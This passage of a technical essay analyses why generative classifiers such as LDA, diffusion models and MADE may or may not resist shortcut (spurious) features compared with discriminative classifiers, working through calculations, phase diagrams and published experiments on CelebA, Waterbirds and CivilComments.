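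Much of LDA's advantage therefore comes from the units in which it measures features, rather than from having to explain every feature. LDA does estimate a mean for all 1,026 features, but a discriminative classifier gets the same protection from the features' within-class standard deviations alone. These standard deviations are themselves part of a generative model, but only a small part, and one can compute them before training an ordinary classifier. It is less clear how to do this for a photograph, where the core feature is not one of the inputs and the network has to find it first.

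### The cost of irrelevant features

Chance differences between the estimated class means of the noise features also affect LDA's predictions. The earlier estimate that they shift the log-odds by about 11 was for naive Bayes with known variances, which is a simplified version of LDA. It follows from a short calculation for one noise feature, with each class mean estimated from n/2 examples:

1. Each estimated class mean has a variance of s²/(n/2), so the difference between the two has a variance of 4s²/n.
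2. The weight is this difference divided by s², so the weight has a variance of 4/(ns²).
3. On a new example, the feature has a variance of s², so its contribution to the log-odds has a variance of 4/n.

The d noise features contribute independently, so together they add an error with a standard deviation of √(4d/n), which is 11.3 for d = 1,024 and n = 32. The noise variance s² cancels out, again because LDA doesn't depend on the scale of the features.

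Whether this matters depends on the core feature's contribution, 2/σ² for a typical example:

| σ | Core term | Shortcut term | Error from noise features | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89 | 4.4 | 11.3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 11.3 | 80% | 54% |

At σ = 0.6, reducing the error from the noise features to half the core term would take about 530 training examples. Modeling the whole input therefore has a disadvantage, which grows with the number of irrelevant features and matters most when the core feature is weak.

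This explains why LDA's advantage disappears at σ = 0.6, but not why LDA ends up less accurate than logistic regression. For B = 1, the max-margin calculation at σ = 0.6 gives logistic regression an accuracy of 79% on the majority and 54% on the minority, almost the same as the simplified LDA. The version that Li and colleagues tested is harder to fit because it doesn't assume that the features are independent. With 1,026 features, it has to estimate all 526,851 distinct entries of the covariance matrix.

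### How to compute LDA with more features than examples

With 32 examples, LDA can't be computed from its formula. After subtracting the class means, the examples vary in only 30 directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. This problem affects every training set with 1,026 examples or fewer in the main experiment, as well as the whole phase diagram described below.

Li and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this problem, but their published code should show what they did. The choice matters because the usual workarounds produce very different classifiers.

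One option is to add a small constant λ to the diagonal of Σ, which makes it invertible, and let λ shrink towards zero. The inverse then greatly magnifies the directions in which the training examples of a class do not vary. With more features than examples, some of these directions separate the two class means. The resulting LDA weights give every training example of a class the same output. The max-margin solution does the same here, because every training example has a margin of exactly 1. Both methods give the smallest weights with this property, so they produce the same classifier, up to a scale factor. This version of LDA would therefore rely on the shortcut as much as logistic regression does. Li and colleagues found a clear difference between the two classifiers with only 16 examples, so they can't have used this version.

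A second option is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ only in the directions where the training examples vary and ignores the rest. With the original features, the 1,024 noise features dominate the covariance matrix, so its nonzero eigenvalues, which measure the variance in each of the 30 directions, are all of similar size. If they were exactly equal, the pseudoinverse would be proportional to the matrix itself, and LDA would multiply by the variance where it should divide. At B = 1 and σ = 0.15, before counting random errors, the shortcut would get about 13 times the weight of the core feature, the opposite of the published result.

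Scikit-learn avoids this problem. According to its documentation, *LinearDiscriminantAnalysis* defaults to a method based on the singular value decomposition, with no regularization. In an old version of the code, preserved as Debian's *lda.py*, this method first divides every feature by its within-class standard deviation, then applies the decomposition and keeps only the directions whose singular value exceeds a small tolerance. Every rescaled feature has a within-class variance of 1, so confusing multiplication with division does no systematic harm. The predictions also don't depend on B or s, even when there are more features than examples.

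A rough calculation for this method, with n = 32, gives results much like those that Li and colleagues describe:

| σ | LDA, average | LDA, minority | Logistic regression (B = 1), average | Logistic regression (B = 1), minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 80% | 79% | 78% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 51% | 77% | 54% |

At σ = 0.15, the two classifiers have similar average accuracy and LDA has almost no gap between the groups. At σ = 0.6, LDA is worse on both measures. In the calculation, LDA also puts less weight on the noise features, relative to the core feature, than logistic regression does. The accuracies are approximate because the calculation treats the nonzero eigenvalues as nearly equal, but the differences between the rows are too large for this approximation to explain.

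Another option is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a compromise between it and a simpler matrix. scikit-learn's guide *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* recommends shrinkage because the ordinary estimate is poor when there are few examples. Complete shrinkage keeps only the variances, which gives a classifier close to the simplified LDA of the previous section. That classifier would be almost perfect with 32 examples at σ = 0.15, while logistic regression averages no more than about 90% for any B. This gap fits less well with Li and colleagues' finding that average accuracies were similar.

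Scikit-learn's default method is therefore the most likely of these, though the evidence is indirect. Rerunning the experiment with about 1,024 training examples would help distinguish it from shrinkage. At that size, some nonzero eigenvalues are very small, and dividing by them should visibly lower LDA's accuracy unless shrinkage prevents it.

If Li and colleagues did use a pseudoinverse, some of LDA's robustness on the smallest training sets may be an artifact of it. With 16 examples and ρ = 0.9, about 19% of training sets contain no example that contradicts the shortcut. In those sets, the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and doesn't vary within either class. Under a Gaussian model, zero variance would make the shortcut infinitely strong evidence, but the pseudoinverse drops directions without variation, so LDA would give the shortcut a weight of zero.

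### Phase diagrams

To find out when each classifier wins, Li and colleagues varied B and s² with n = 32 and 1,024 features in total. At each combination, they recorded which classifier had the higher average accuracy and which did better out of distribution, meaning on the minority. They call the resulting map a generalization phase diagram, after the diagrams that show at which pressures and temperatures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. It has four regions:

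- LDA is better on both measures, typically when s² is high.
- Logistic regression is better on both, when s² is low.
- Logistic regression is better on average and LDA is better on the minority, at moderate s² and a sufficiently large B.
- LDA is better on average and logistic regression is better on the minority. This is extremely rare.

Li and colleagues explain the regions by what logistic regression does. Large noise features let it overfit, and a strong shortcut rescues its average accuracy at the expense of the minority. The max-margin formula makes it possible to check this. If LDA rescales its features first, its accuracy is about 80% in both groups at every point of the diagram for σ = 0.15, so only logistic regression changes:

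| s² | B | Logistic regression, average | Logistic regression, minority | Better on average | Better on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | over 99% | over 99% | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| 0.36 | 1 | 78% | 54% | LDA, narrowly | LDA |
| 0.36 | 2 | 89% | 19% | Logistic regression | LDA |
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 51% | LDA | LDA |

These four points fall in the three main regions, which lie where Li and colleagues found them. The first row shows that, with only 32 examples, logistic regression can handle 1,024 irrelevant features and a shortcut, as long as the noise is small. Memorizing an example then takes larger weights than fitting it with the core feature. LDA gains nothing from the smaller noise, because it divides the noise features by their standard deviation, which restores their influence.

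The fourth region, where logistic regression has lower average accuracy than LDA but higher accuracy on the minority, is rare. Logistic regression usually does better on the majority than on the minority, while LDA does about equally well on both. So if logistic regression is more accurate than LDA on the minority, it is normally more accurate on average too.

Li and colleagues drew the diagram for several values of σ and found that LDA uses the shortcut and the noise features more as σ increases. They conclude that neither classifier is better in every case, even on data this simple. They add that B and s² have no upper limit, so generative classifiers should do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger.

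This last point is true of the diagram but depends on its axes. The noise in the core feature has no upper limit either, and raising σ favors logistic regression. So does adding irrelevant features while keeping their total squared length, ds², fixed. The max-margin solution is then unchanged, while LDA's errors grow with d. The diagram also keeps ρ at 0.9, although "a stronger shortcut" could just as well mean a more reliable one.

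Li and colleagues also assign their five image and text benchmarks to these regions, placing Waterbirds in the first, for example, and CelebA in the third. They base the assignments on which classifier did better on each benchmark, and they acknowledge that B and s² are hard to map onto real images or text. The assignments therefore describe the results and could not have predicted them.

### When the shortcut is almost perfect

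LDA is misspecified for this data set because it fits a Gaussian to a shortcut that takes only two values. Sanghavi (2025) warns in *Generative Models for Classification* that LDA may perform worse when the true distribution is far from Gaussian.

The consequences depend on ρ. With unlimited data, LDA's shortcut weight is 2m/((1 − m²)B), so a shortcut value of +B adds 2m/(1 − m²) to the log-odds. In terms of ρ, this is

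(2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

The correct term is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Both become infinite as ρ approaches 1, but LDA's does so far more quickly. At σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes a fixed 89:

| ρ | Shortcut term, LDA | Shortcut term, exact | Minority error, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | below 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 2.9 | below 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 4.6 | 0.16% |
| 0.995 | 99.5 | 5.3 | 79% |

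At ρ = 0.995, LDA gives a minority example of class +1 log-odds of 88.9c − 99.5, where c is the example's core value. LDA therefore classifies it correctly only if c is above 1.12, which is 0.8 standard deviations above the class mean of 1. LDA misclassifies about 79% of minority examples, while the exact rule misclassifies about one in 5.5 billion.

The Gaussian's thin tails cause this failure. At ρ = 0.995, the shortcut's mean in class +1 is 0.99B and its standard deviation is 0.14B, so the value −B lies 14 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian gives such a value almost no probability, although one example in 200 has it. LDA therefore assigns the example to the other class, even when its core feature is nearly flawless.

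More data would not help, because it only brings the estimates closer to these weights. A better model of the shortcut, one that allows two values within each class, would recover the exact term of 5.3, and the core feature would again determine almost every classification.

The same misspecification contributes to LDA's poor results at σ = 0.6, even at ρ = 0.9. The shortcut contributes 4.4 when it should contribute 2.2, and this error matters because the core feature contributes only 5.6. With unlimited data, LDA would misclassify 37% of the minority, compared with 15.7% for the exact rule that logistic regression approaches. LDA does worse than logistic regression at σ = 0.6 mainly because of estimation errors if the training set is small, but with a very large training set the cause is its incorrect model of the shortcut.

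## Can a likelihood model take shortcuts of its own?

LDA computes the class means of every feature directly, so it can't overlook how a feature relates to the label. A neural network trained on −log p(x|y) can overlook this relationship, because the label is one input among many and most of what lowers the network's loss has nothing to do with the label. This casts doubt on two premises of the argument: that learning one feature does not interfere with learning another, and that the model learns how each feature relates to the label.

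### The label is worth at most one bit

The average loss of a generative classifier pθ(x|y) splits into three parts:

average loss = H(x) − I(x;y) + model error.

H(x) is the entropy of the inputs, the lowest average loss any model could reach without seeing the labels. I(x;y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the label lowers that minimum. The model error measures how far the model's densities are from the true p(x|y) and is zero only if the model is exact.

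Mutual information is symmetric, so the label gives as much information about the image as the image gives about the label. With two classes, this information is at most one bit, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In CelebA, where 15% of the people are blond, it is at most 0.61 bits.

Encoding the image itself takes far more bits. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so at an illustrative 3 bits per value it takes about 36,900 bits. A model that ignored the label but was otherwise perfect would exceed the lowest possible loss by at most one bit, or 0.003%. It would be useless as a classifier, because it would give each image the same probability under every class. Researchers usually report this loss in bits per value, to two decimal places. At this image size, a difference of 0.01 amounts to 123 bits, so readers can't tell from the reported figure whether a model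 uses the label at all.

The running example has the same imbalance. If a model overestimates the variance of each of the 1,024 noise features by 10%, its loss rises by about 2.3 nats, more than three times the increase from ignoring the label. Yet this error doesn't affect classification if it is the same in both classes.

The loss is lowest when the model uses the label correctly, even if the label affects only a small share of it. The model can still neglect the label when capacity, data or training time is limited, because training then favors whatever reduces the loss most.

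The one-bit limit also assumes a model that could describe the inputs perfectly without the label. A less flexible model can gain more from the label. At σ = 0.15, the core feature has two narrow peaks, at +1 and −1. Without the label, a model that can only fit a single Gaussian has to cover both peaks with one wide curve and loses 1.9 nats. A model that can represent two peaks loses only 0.69 nats, or one bit.

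### Models that fit images well and classify them badly

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, made this argument about the likelihood objective and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The label is then worth at most 3.3 bits per image. One of their models was a version of Glow, which converts an image into a vector through a series of reversible steps and fits one Gaussian per class to the result. The other was PixelCNN++, which predicts the pixels one after another. They trained each with the likelihood loss alone and then with an extra cross-entropy term for the label:

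| | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow, extra label term | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, extra label term | 85.8% | 3.34 |

In both cases, the model that fitted the images better was the worse classifier. For PixelCNN++, the gain in accuracy came with a loss of about 890 bits of log-likelihood per image, hundreds of times the information the label could carry. On handwritten digits, however, Glow reached 96.9% accuracy with the likelihood loss alone. Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to how much uncertainty about the image remains once the class is known. For a digit, the average image of its class predicts most pixels well, but knowing that a picture shows a cat doesn't tell you where the cat is or how it is sitting.

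To check this, they pasted digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per value, and the model began to assign high likelihoods to blends of two images, an error about as bad as the CIFAR-10 model's. Accuracy stayed at 98%, but these models all had the extra label term, so the experiment doesn't show how well likelihood training alone would have picked out the digits.

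The extra term is an awkward remedy for shortcut learning. For Glow, it weights the label's cross-entropy 3,072 times as heavily as the likelihood, because the image has 3,072 values. It also brings back the gradient starvation that generative training was supposed to avoid.

Later models made a label term less necessary. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion-type model on the likelihood objective without one. It reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per value, close to the 95.4% of a comparable discriminative network. The likelihood objective can therefore lead to poor classification, but it does not have to. A deeper version lowered the loss to 3.08, or about 90 fewer bits per image, without changing the accuracy. Despite its accuracy on CIFAR-10, the generative model was less robust than the discriminative network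 on corrupted images other than noisy ones, scoring 75.7% against 80.2%.

Li and colleagues found a closer connection between loss and accuracy. As their diffusion model trained on CelebA, its validation loss fell and its class-balanced accuracy rose, and on Waterbirds both got worse when the model overfitted. This compares stages of training in a single model, which is a weaker test than comparing different models. They also note that a model can generate poor images and still classify well. An early checkpoint produced obviously flawed images but had a class-balanced accuracy of 90%, because the classifier only needs to score the correct class higher than the others.

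A likelihood model can also fail to outperform other classifiers because its likelihood estimates are noisy. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) studied a model that represents an image as 680 tokens and predicts them from coarse to fine. Adding noise too faint to see changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably changed the likelihood. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, combining the likelihoods of ten such noisy copies of each image raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% with no further training. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from irrelevant variation in the likelihoods, and the model had learned more about the classes than its original predictions showed.

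Chen and colleagues got a similar gain, to 88.7%, by fine-tuning the model to make each image more likely under its own label and less likely under a wrong one. But when they used both methods, the fine-tuning lowered accuracy on sketches from 40.4% to 36.0%. They suggest that it focuses the model on class information that helps within the training distribution but transfers less well to large shifts. The fine-tuning did improve accuracy on several other shifted test sets.

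### Predicting the core feature from the shortcut

In the chain-rule form of the loss, a model can predict a feature from earlier features instead of from the label. If the shortcut comes before the core feature, the model can already predict the core feature well from the shortcut. The calculation below is for the running example, and the experiments described so far do not isolate this effect.

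Because σ is small, the core feature practically reveals the label. On its own, it therefore gives the label its full value of 0.69 nats. Once the model has seen the shortcut, the label adds less:

| ρ | Gain from the label when predicting the shortcut | Gain from the label when then predicting the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 |

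The gain in the last column is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the shortcut, −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, using the label lowers the loss by only 0.11 nats on a majority example, where the shortcut already gives the right value, but by 2.3 nats on a minority example. Minority examples are a tenth of the data but supply 71% of the average gain, so the incentive to use the label comes mostly from examples where it disagrees with the shortcut.

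Suppose a network learns exactly how the shortcut depends on the label, but predicts the core feature from the shortcut alone. For a minority example with label +1, a shortcut value of −B and a core value of 1, the shortcut contributes −2.2 to the log-odds. The core feature contributes nothing, because the network gives it the same probability under both labels. The network therefore predicts −1 with 90% confidence, whereas an exact model would have log-odds of about 87 in favor of +1.

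This network would misclassify every minority example, even though its loss is only 0.33 nats above the minimum. It models the core feature and predicts it well, but doesn't use it to classify.

Gradient starvation can also occur in a likelihood model. When the core feature has two narrow peaks, predicting it mostly means predicting which peak it belongs to, and the likelihood loss for that choice is a cross-entropy. The label always identifies the correct peak, while the shortcut does so 90% of the time. Once the network relies on the shortcut, the average gradient towards using the label falls from 0.5 to 0.18, as it did for the core weight in a discriminative classifier. If the noise features also come before the core feature in the order, the network can use them to memorize the training examples where the shortcut is wrong.

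However, the network does not have to learn the core feature's link to the label perfectly. Suppose that when label and shortcut disagree, it assigns a 50% probability to the core feature following the label, and when they agree, it assigns a 5% probability to the core feature contradicting both. The core value in the minority example is then ten times as probable under the right label as under the wrong one, which just outweighs the shortcut's 9-to-1 odds in favor of the wrong label. As long as ρ is below 1, a flexible enough network that keeps lowering its expected loss will eventually learn the link this well.

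Naive Bayes avoids the problem because it predicts each feature from the label alone. But this causes a different problem in real images, where a background covers many pixels. Naive Bayes counts each copy of a feature as new evidence, so 41 identical copies of the shortcut, contributing 2.2 each, would outweigh a typical core value, which contributes 89. An exact chain-rule model counts the shortcut only once, because the first copy predicts the others.

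A simple experiment could test whether this mechanism matters by training the same autoregressive network on the running example twice, once with the shortcut first and once with the core feature first. The exact densities, and therefore the ideal classifier, are the same for both orders. With the core feature first, the network has only the label to predict it from. The network can then predict the shortcut from the core feature, so the core feature would decide the class. If the network completely ignored the label for whichever feature came second, its accuracy on the minority would be 0% with the shortcut first and almost 100% with the core feature first. The Gaussian data that Kasa and colleagues used for their chain-rule model would suit this test.

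Chen and colleagues' method can measure this effect in images. They compare each token's probability given the label and the earlier tokens with its probability given the earlier tokens alone. The average log ratio of the two is the label's remaining gain, the quantity in the table above. They used this comparison to highlight the parts of a picture that support a class. On images with a known shortcut, it could show whether the tokens that carry the core feature still depend on the label.

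Their results also suggest that the order could matter in practice. The likelihood of the first few scales was about as good as the full likelihood at placing the right class among the top ten, although the first five scales contain only 55 of the 680 tokens. A shortcut visible at low resolution, such as background color, would come before a core feature that depends on fine detail.

Diffusion models have no fixed order, but noise can have a similar effect. If training adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, a shortcut of size 5 remains easy to detect, while a core feature of size 1 is mostly hidden. The model can then use the shortcut to predict the core feature. Li and colleagues report one sign that their model did not just rely on this kind of prediction on CelebA. When they generated images from the same starting noise at successive checkpoints, the last one showed a blond man. But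 a single image can't show how often the model separates hair color from gender.

### When capacity runs short

Both mechanisms are worse if the model can represent only some of the features. In one example, a linear autoencoder has to compress two features into a single number and then reconstruct them from it. The core feature has σ = 0.15 and an overall variance of 1.02. The other feature is a background with a variance of 9 and no relation to the label.

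The average squared reconstruction error is 1.02 if the number encodes the background and 9 if it encodes the core feature. Training therefore keeps the background and drops the core feature, and a classifier that sees only this number can do no better than chance.

If the background is instead a shortcut with B = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the best single number mixes the two features, but the shortcut contributes 10.8 times as much as the core feature. The number's sign therefore matches the shortcut's on almost every minority example.

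Giving the model a separate mean for each class solves the first version of this problem. The compressed number then only has to describe how an example differs from its class mean. It still encodes only the background, but the error falls from 1.02 to 0.02 because the class means account for almost all the variation in the core feature. The model classifies an example by reconstructing it under each label and picking the label with the smaller error. The reconstructed core value is typically off by 0.15 under the right label and by about 2 under the wrong one, so the model still classifies by the core feature.

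The class means take up no room in the compressed number, but a neural network usually processes the label with the same weights it uses for everything else. A class mean also helps only if the class is visible in the average image, which is largely true of digits but not of cats in varying places and poses.

The preference for high variance also depends on the loss. Squared error counts a large feature more than a small one. A Gaussian likelihood with a fitted variance for each feature doesn't, since changing a feature's units only adds a constant to the loss.

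### Learning by reconstruction

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, give evidence from real images that reconstruction favors the wrong features. They used principal component analysis, which splits a set of images into perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the pixel variance each explains. A linear autoencoder keeps the top directions. Balestriero and LeCun trained an ordinary classifier on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, after removing some of the directions from both training and test images. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top directions, which explained 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which explained about 20%.

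The mismatch was small for images without a background and grew with more realistic backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution. During training, nonlinear autoencoders learned the top directions first and the more useful bottom ones much later. Balestriero and LeCun use this to explain why accuracy on recognition tasks keeps improving long after the reconstructions look good.

They also trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether the encoder received an additional label loss. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, while classification accuracy based on their compressed representations ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Like the main loss in Fetaya and colleagues' result, reconstruction error barely depends on the information that matters for classification.

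Balestriero and LeCun considered a remedy, which is to train the autoencoder to repair damaged images. Hiding patches of the image can help, but the best patch size depends on the data set, and it can make matters worse on simple images. They prove that adding Gaussian noise does not help in the linear case. Diffusion models also learn by removing Gaussian noise, but the proof doesn't cover them because they are nonlinear and combine many noise levels.

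Later work mostly supports the diagnosis in simplified settings. In a linear experiment that compressed 20 observed values into 4, *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) found that training for reconstruction gave worse representations than random projections. A plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that reconstruction uses capacity to encode noise. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, for reconstruction concentrated its features in far fewer directions.

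Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compare reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image and never reconstructs the pixels. In their linear theory, reconstruction is better if the irrelevant features are small, and joint embedding is better if they are large. They also prove that a supervised linear model learns to ignore the irrelevant features if it has enough data, whereas reconstruction also needs the alterations used in training to sufficiently match those features.

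These studies concern encoders trained without labels, whereas a generative classifier is trained with them and compares likelihoods between classes. Capacity may also be less limited in practice. Balestriero and LeCun expect a large enough autoencoder to learn the useful features by the end of training, and Li and colleagues' diffusion model for images has 395 million parameters. The bias toward high variance would then mainly delay the learning of those features.

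Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect that a diffusion model does not drop weak features altogether. They compare small networks trained either to denoise or to classify inputs made of a class signal and pure noise. The outcome depends on n · SNR², where n is the number of training examples and SNR is the length of the class signal divided by the typical length of the noise. Above a certain value, the classifier learns the signal and hardly any noise, and below a lower value it does the reverse. The denoising network has a solution on its training path that contains both signal and noise, with the ratio of signal to noise proportional to n · SNR².

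In the running example, with the core feature as the signal, n · SNR² is 1/κ, where κ is the earlier measure of how easily a max-margin classifier can memorize. With 32 examples, n · SNR² is about 0.09. The theorem can't be applied directly at that size, since it requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as n⁷, which is 34 billion for n = 32. Its setting also doesn't include a shortcut, and the denoising network doesn't receive the label. The theorem does support the claim that denoising keeps some of a weak signal where classification would lose it.

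Li and colleagues came close to testing the effect of discarding low-variance detail. Their diffusion models normally work on images compressed by a pretrained VAE. In one variant, they instead cut each image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, kept only the top 4 of each patch's 192 principal components, and rescaled these to similar variances. On tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. We would expect this drop if the discarded components helped to distinguish the birds, but the pretrained VAE was also trained on other images, which could explain part of the difference.

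## Do trained neural networks behave as the argument predicts?

Much of the case for generative classifiers so far has come from formulas and small linear models. Li and colleagues also tested two steps of their argument on neural networks. Using CivilComments, they measured how much different groups of comments contributed to the gradient during training, and they trained one network with three objectives.

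### Gradients during training

For each comment, Li and colleagues computed the length of the loss gradient with respect to all the network's weights. They averaged these lengths separately for the majority and for one minority group, toxic comments about Black people. To make the two kinds of classifier comparable, they divided every value by the majority's average at epoch 5.

In the discriminative network, the majority group's gradient soon vanished, while the minority group's started high and decayed later. In the generative network, the two groups had very similar gradients, which rose slightly during training.

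The discriminative result looks like starvation on the majority followed by memorization of the minority, but the rarity of toxic comments could produce much the same curves. Only about 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic. A network that had learned only this share would give every comment an 11% probability of being toxic, so each toxic comment would have a weight of 0.89 in the gradient and every other comment a weight of 0.11. Toxic comments would therefore start with about eight times the weight of the others, even without a shortcut. The vanishing gradient on the majority also doesn't show which feature the network used, because the gradient would vanish too if the network had fitted those comments with the core feature.

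It isn't clear that the shortcut misleads the classifier on this minority group. If mentions of Black people correlate with toxicity in the training data, the shortcut favors the right label for toxic comments about them.

The generative network's persistent gradient is even weaker evidence. In a naive Bayes model of the running example with B = 1, correct variances and all class means starting at zero, the gradient from a typical training example initially has a length of about 70. After the model has learned every class mean exactly, the length is still about 54, nearly all of it from the 1,024 noise features. The length would stay at about 70 in a model that used the same means for both classes, even though that model could not classify at all.

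Text has the same imbalance. In CivilComments, the label provides at most 0.51 bits of information about each comment, so nearly all of the generative network's gradient comes from predicting words, whatever it has learned about toxicity. It would be more informative to track how much more probable the minority comments become under the right label than under the wrong one.

### One network, three objectives

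In their second test, Li and colleagues trained versions of an autoregressive transformer on CivilComments, all with the same architecture and number of parameters. The discriminative version, trained only on p(y|x), scored 91.4% on average and 35.7% on the worst group. A hybrid trained on both p(x) and p(y|x) scored 91.7% and 35.4%. The generative version, trained on p(x|y), scored 79.8% and 61.4%.

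The hybrid differs from the generative version only in that the label comes after the comment instead of before it. The network therefore predicts the words without the label, then predicts the label from the words. Both versions have to model every word.

Li and colleagues conclude that generative training does not help simply by teaching the network better features. The hybrid result supports this but doesn't show which features the hybrid learned. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on making classifiers robust by adjusting only their last stage, starts from the idea that classifiers often fail under spurious correlations because of their decision rule, not because they lack useful features. The hybrid may likewise have computed good features but not used them, as happened with the classifier in the blue-patch experiment with Chroma-VAE.

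The generative version did better on the worst group, but its average accuracy was only 79.8%, lower than the roughly 88.6% it would have achieved by always answering "not toxic". An average that low means that it labeled at least 10% of the harmless comments as toxic.

Across five image and text benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers had better worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy than every discriminative method they tried, and better in-distribution accuracy on three.

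Model size does not seem to explain these results. The diffusion model for images was about 15 times as large as ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or the tissue images. On CivilComments, the benchmark's discriminative model was larger than the generative one (67 million parameters versus 42 million). Enlarging the generative classifier helped on CivilComments and satellite images. On the tissue images, though, a generative model did better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

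### Denoising compared with classification

The theory by Han and colleagues described earlier gives one reason why denoising might teach a network features that classification leaves out. On inputs made of a class signal and pure noise, the denoising network learns both, in a ratio proportional to n · SNR². The classifier switches sharply from memorizing the noise to learning the signal as n · SNR² rises. Its training loss reaches at most 0.1 either way, so we can't tell from the loss which it has learned.

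The signal and the noise occupy separate patches of each input. The signal is one of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, depending on the class. Each neuron computes the dot product of its weights with a patch and squares it. The size of the dot product with the signal measures how much the neuron has learned the signal, and likewise for the noise patch of each training example.

The two networks differ in how these dot products grow early in training. In the classifier, each grows in proportion to its current size, so growth is exponential and a small difference in rates soon becomes a large difference in size. If the signal's dot product grows at twice the exponential rate of the noise's, it will have grown 10,000-fold by the time the noise's has grown 100-fold.

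In the denoising network, early growth is roughly linear. With weights w, signal μ and noise patch ξ, each step adds an amount proportional to

‖w‖²‖μ‖² for the signal and ‖w‖²‖ξ‖²/n for the noise.

The noise grows more slowly by a factor of n because each noise patch occurs in only one training example, while the signal recurs throughout its class. The ratio of learned signal to learned noise is n‖μ‖²/‖ξ‖², or n · SNR². Linear growth preserves this ratio, whereas exponential growth would magnify it.

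In this theory, the classifier's imbalance is already in place by the end of the exponential stage. Every example keeps at least a fixed share of its gradient during that stage. The examples lose their gradient only afterwards, so gradient starvation does not cause the imbalance.

Han and colleagues tested the theory on 30 examples with 1,000 dimensions per patch. Noise dominated the classifier within about 20 steps when n · SNR² was 0.75, while the signal did when it was 6.75. The denoising network learned both signal and noise, in a ratio that followed n · SNR².

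Another experiment used 100 images, each pairing a handwritten zero or one with a patch of random noise. With the digits at a tenth of their original brightness, the classifier mostly responded to the noise patch, while the denoising network reconstructed both the digit and the noise. At half brightness, the classifier mostly responded to the digit, and the denoising network still learned both.

Learning both the signal and the noise is not always an advantage. At n · SNR² = 6.75, the classifier learned only the signal, whereas the denoising network still used part of its capacity on the noise.

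Han and colleagues connect the classifier's behavior to shortcut learning, but their noise doesn't predict the label, so it isn't a shortcut. Their denoising network also never classifies anything, so their theory can't show that a generative classifier would use the weak features it retains. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers a classifier with a core feature and a shortcut, but there is no equivalent proof for denoising networks.

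### A density model that relied on the shortcut

Kasa and colleagues report the opposite of what Li and colleagues' argument predicts. They object that most earlier comparisons changed the architecture along with the objective. Li and colleagues' image experiments are open to this criticism, but their test with three objectives is not.

Kasa and colleagues used data much like the running example, with ρ = 0.9 and a shortcut that varies slightly around each of its two values. They compared two networks:

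- The discriminative one was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary feedforward network, with 17,410 parameters.
- The generative one was MADE, with 18,440 parameters. MADE predicts every feature from the label and the features before it, and it gives each prediction as a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation.

Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, used the same optimizer and batch size, and stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for 50 epochs. Kasa and colleagues chose these networks over LDA and logistic regression because LDA has an exact formula that suits Gaussian data, while logistic regression has to search for its solution step by step.

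The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. MADE learned a curved one that favored the majority, and it failed completely on test inputs with the shortcut removed. The MLP had higher average and worst-group accuracy at every training set size. Adding up to 64 noise features reduced MADE to near-random performance but hardly affected the MLP. Making the core feature more precise helped the MLP but made little difference to MADE.

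A repeat of the comparison used two small transformers, one trained to classify and one to predict the features in sequence. The one trained to classify again did consistently better on the worst group.

These experiments show that a neural network trained on −log p(x|y) can depend heavily on a shortcut, but not that the objective causes this. LDA maximizes the same kind of likelihood on very similar data and gives the shortcut almost no weight when the core feature is consistent, so something about MADE or its training must contribute to the failure.

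One possible explanation is MADE's Gaussian output, which misrepresents the two-peaked shortcut just as LDA does. The calculation for LDA limits how much this can matter for a fully trained MADE with unlimited data. At ρ = 0.9, the shortcut contributes at most 4.4 to the log-odds instead of at most 2.2. On a typical minority example, a core feature still outweighs the shortcut if that feature alone could classify more than about 93% of examples correctly. The Gaussian output is therefore a sufficient explanation only if the core feature is fairly weak. Letting MADE predict two peaks for each feature would test this explanation directly, but Kasa and colleagues did not try it.

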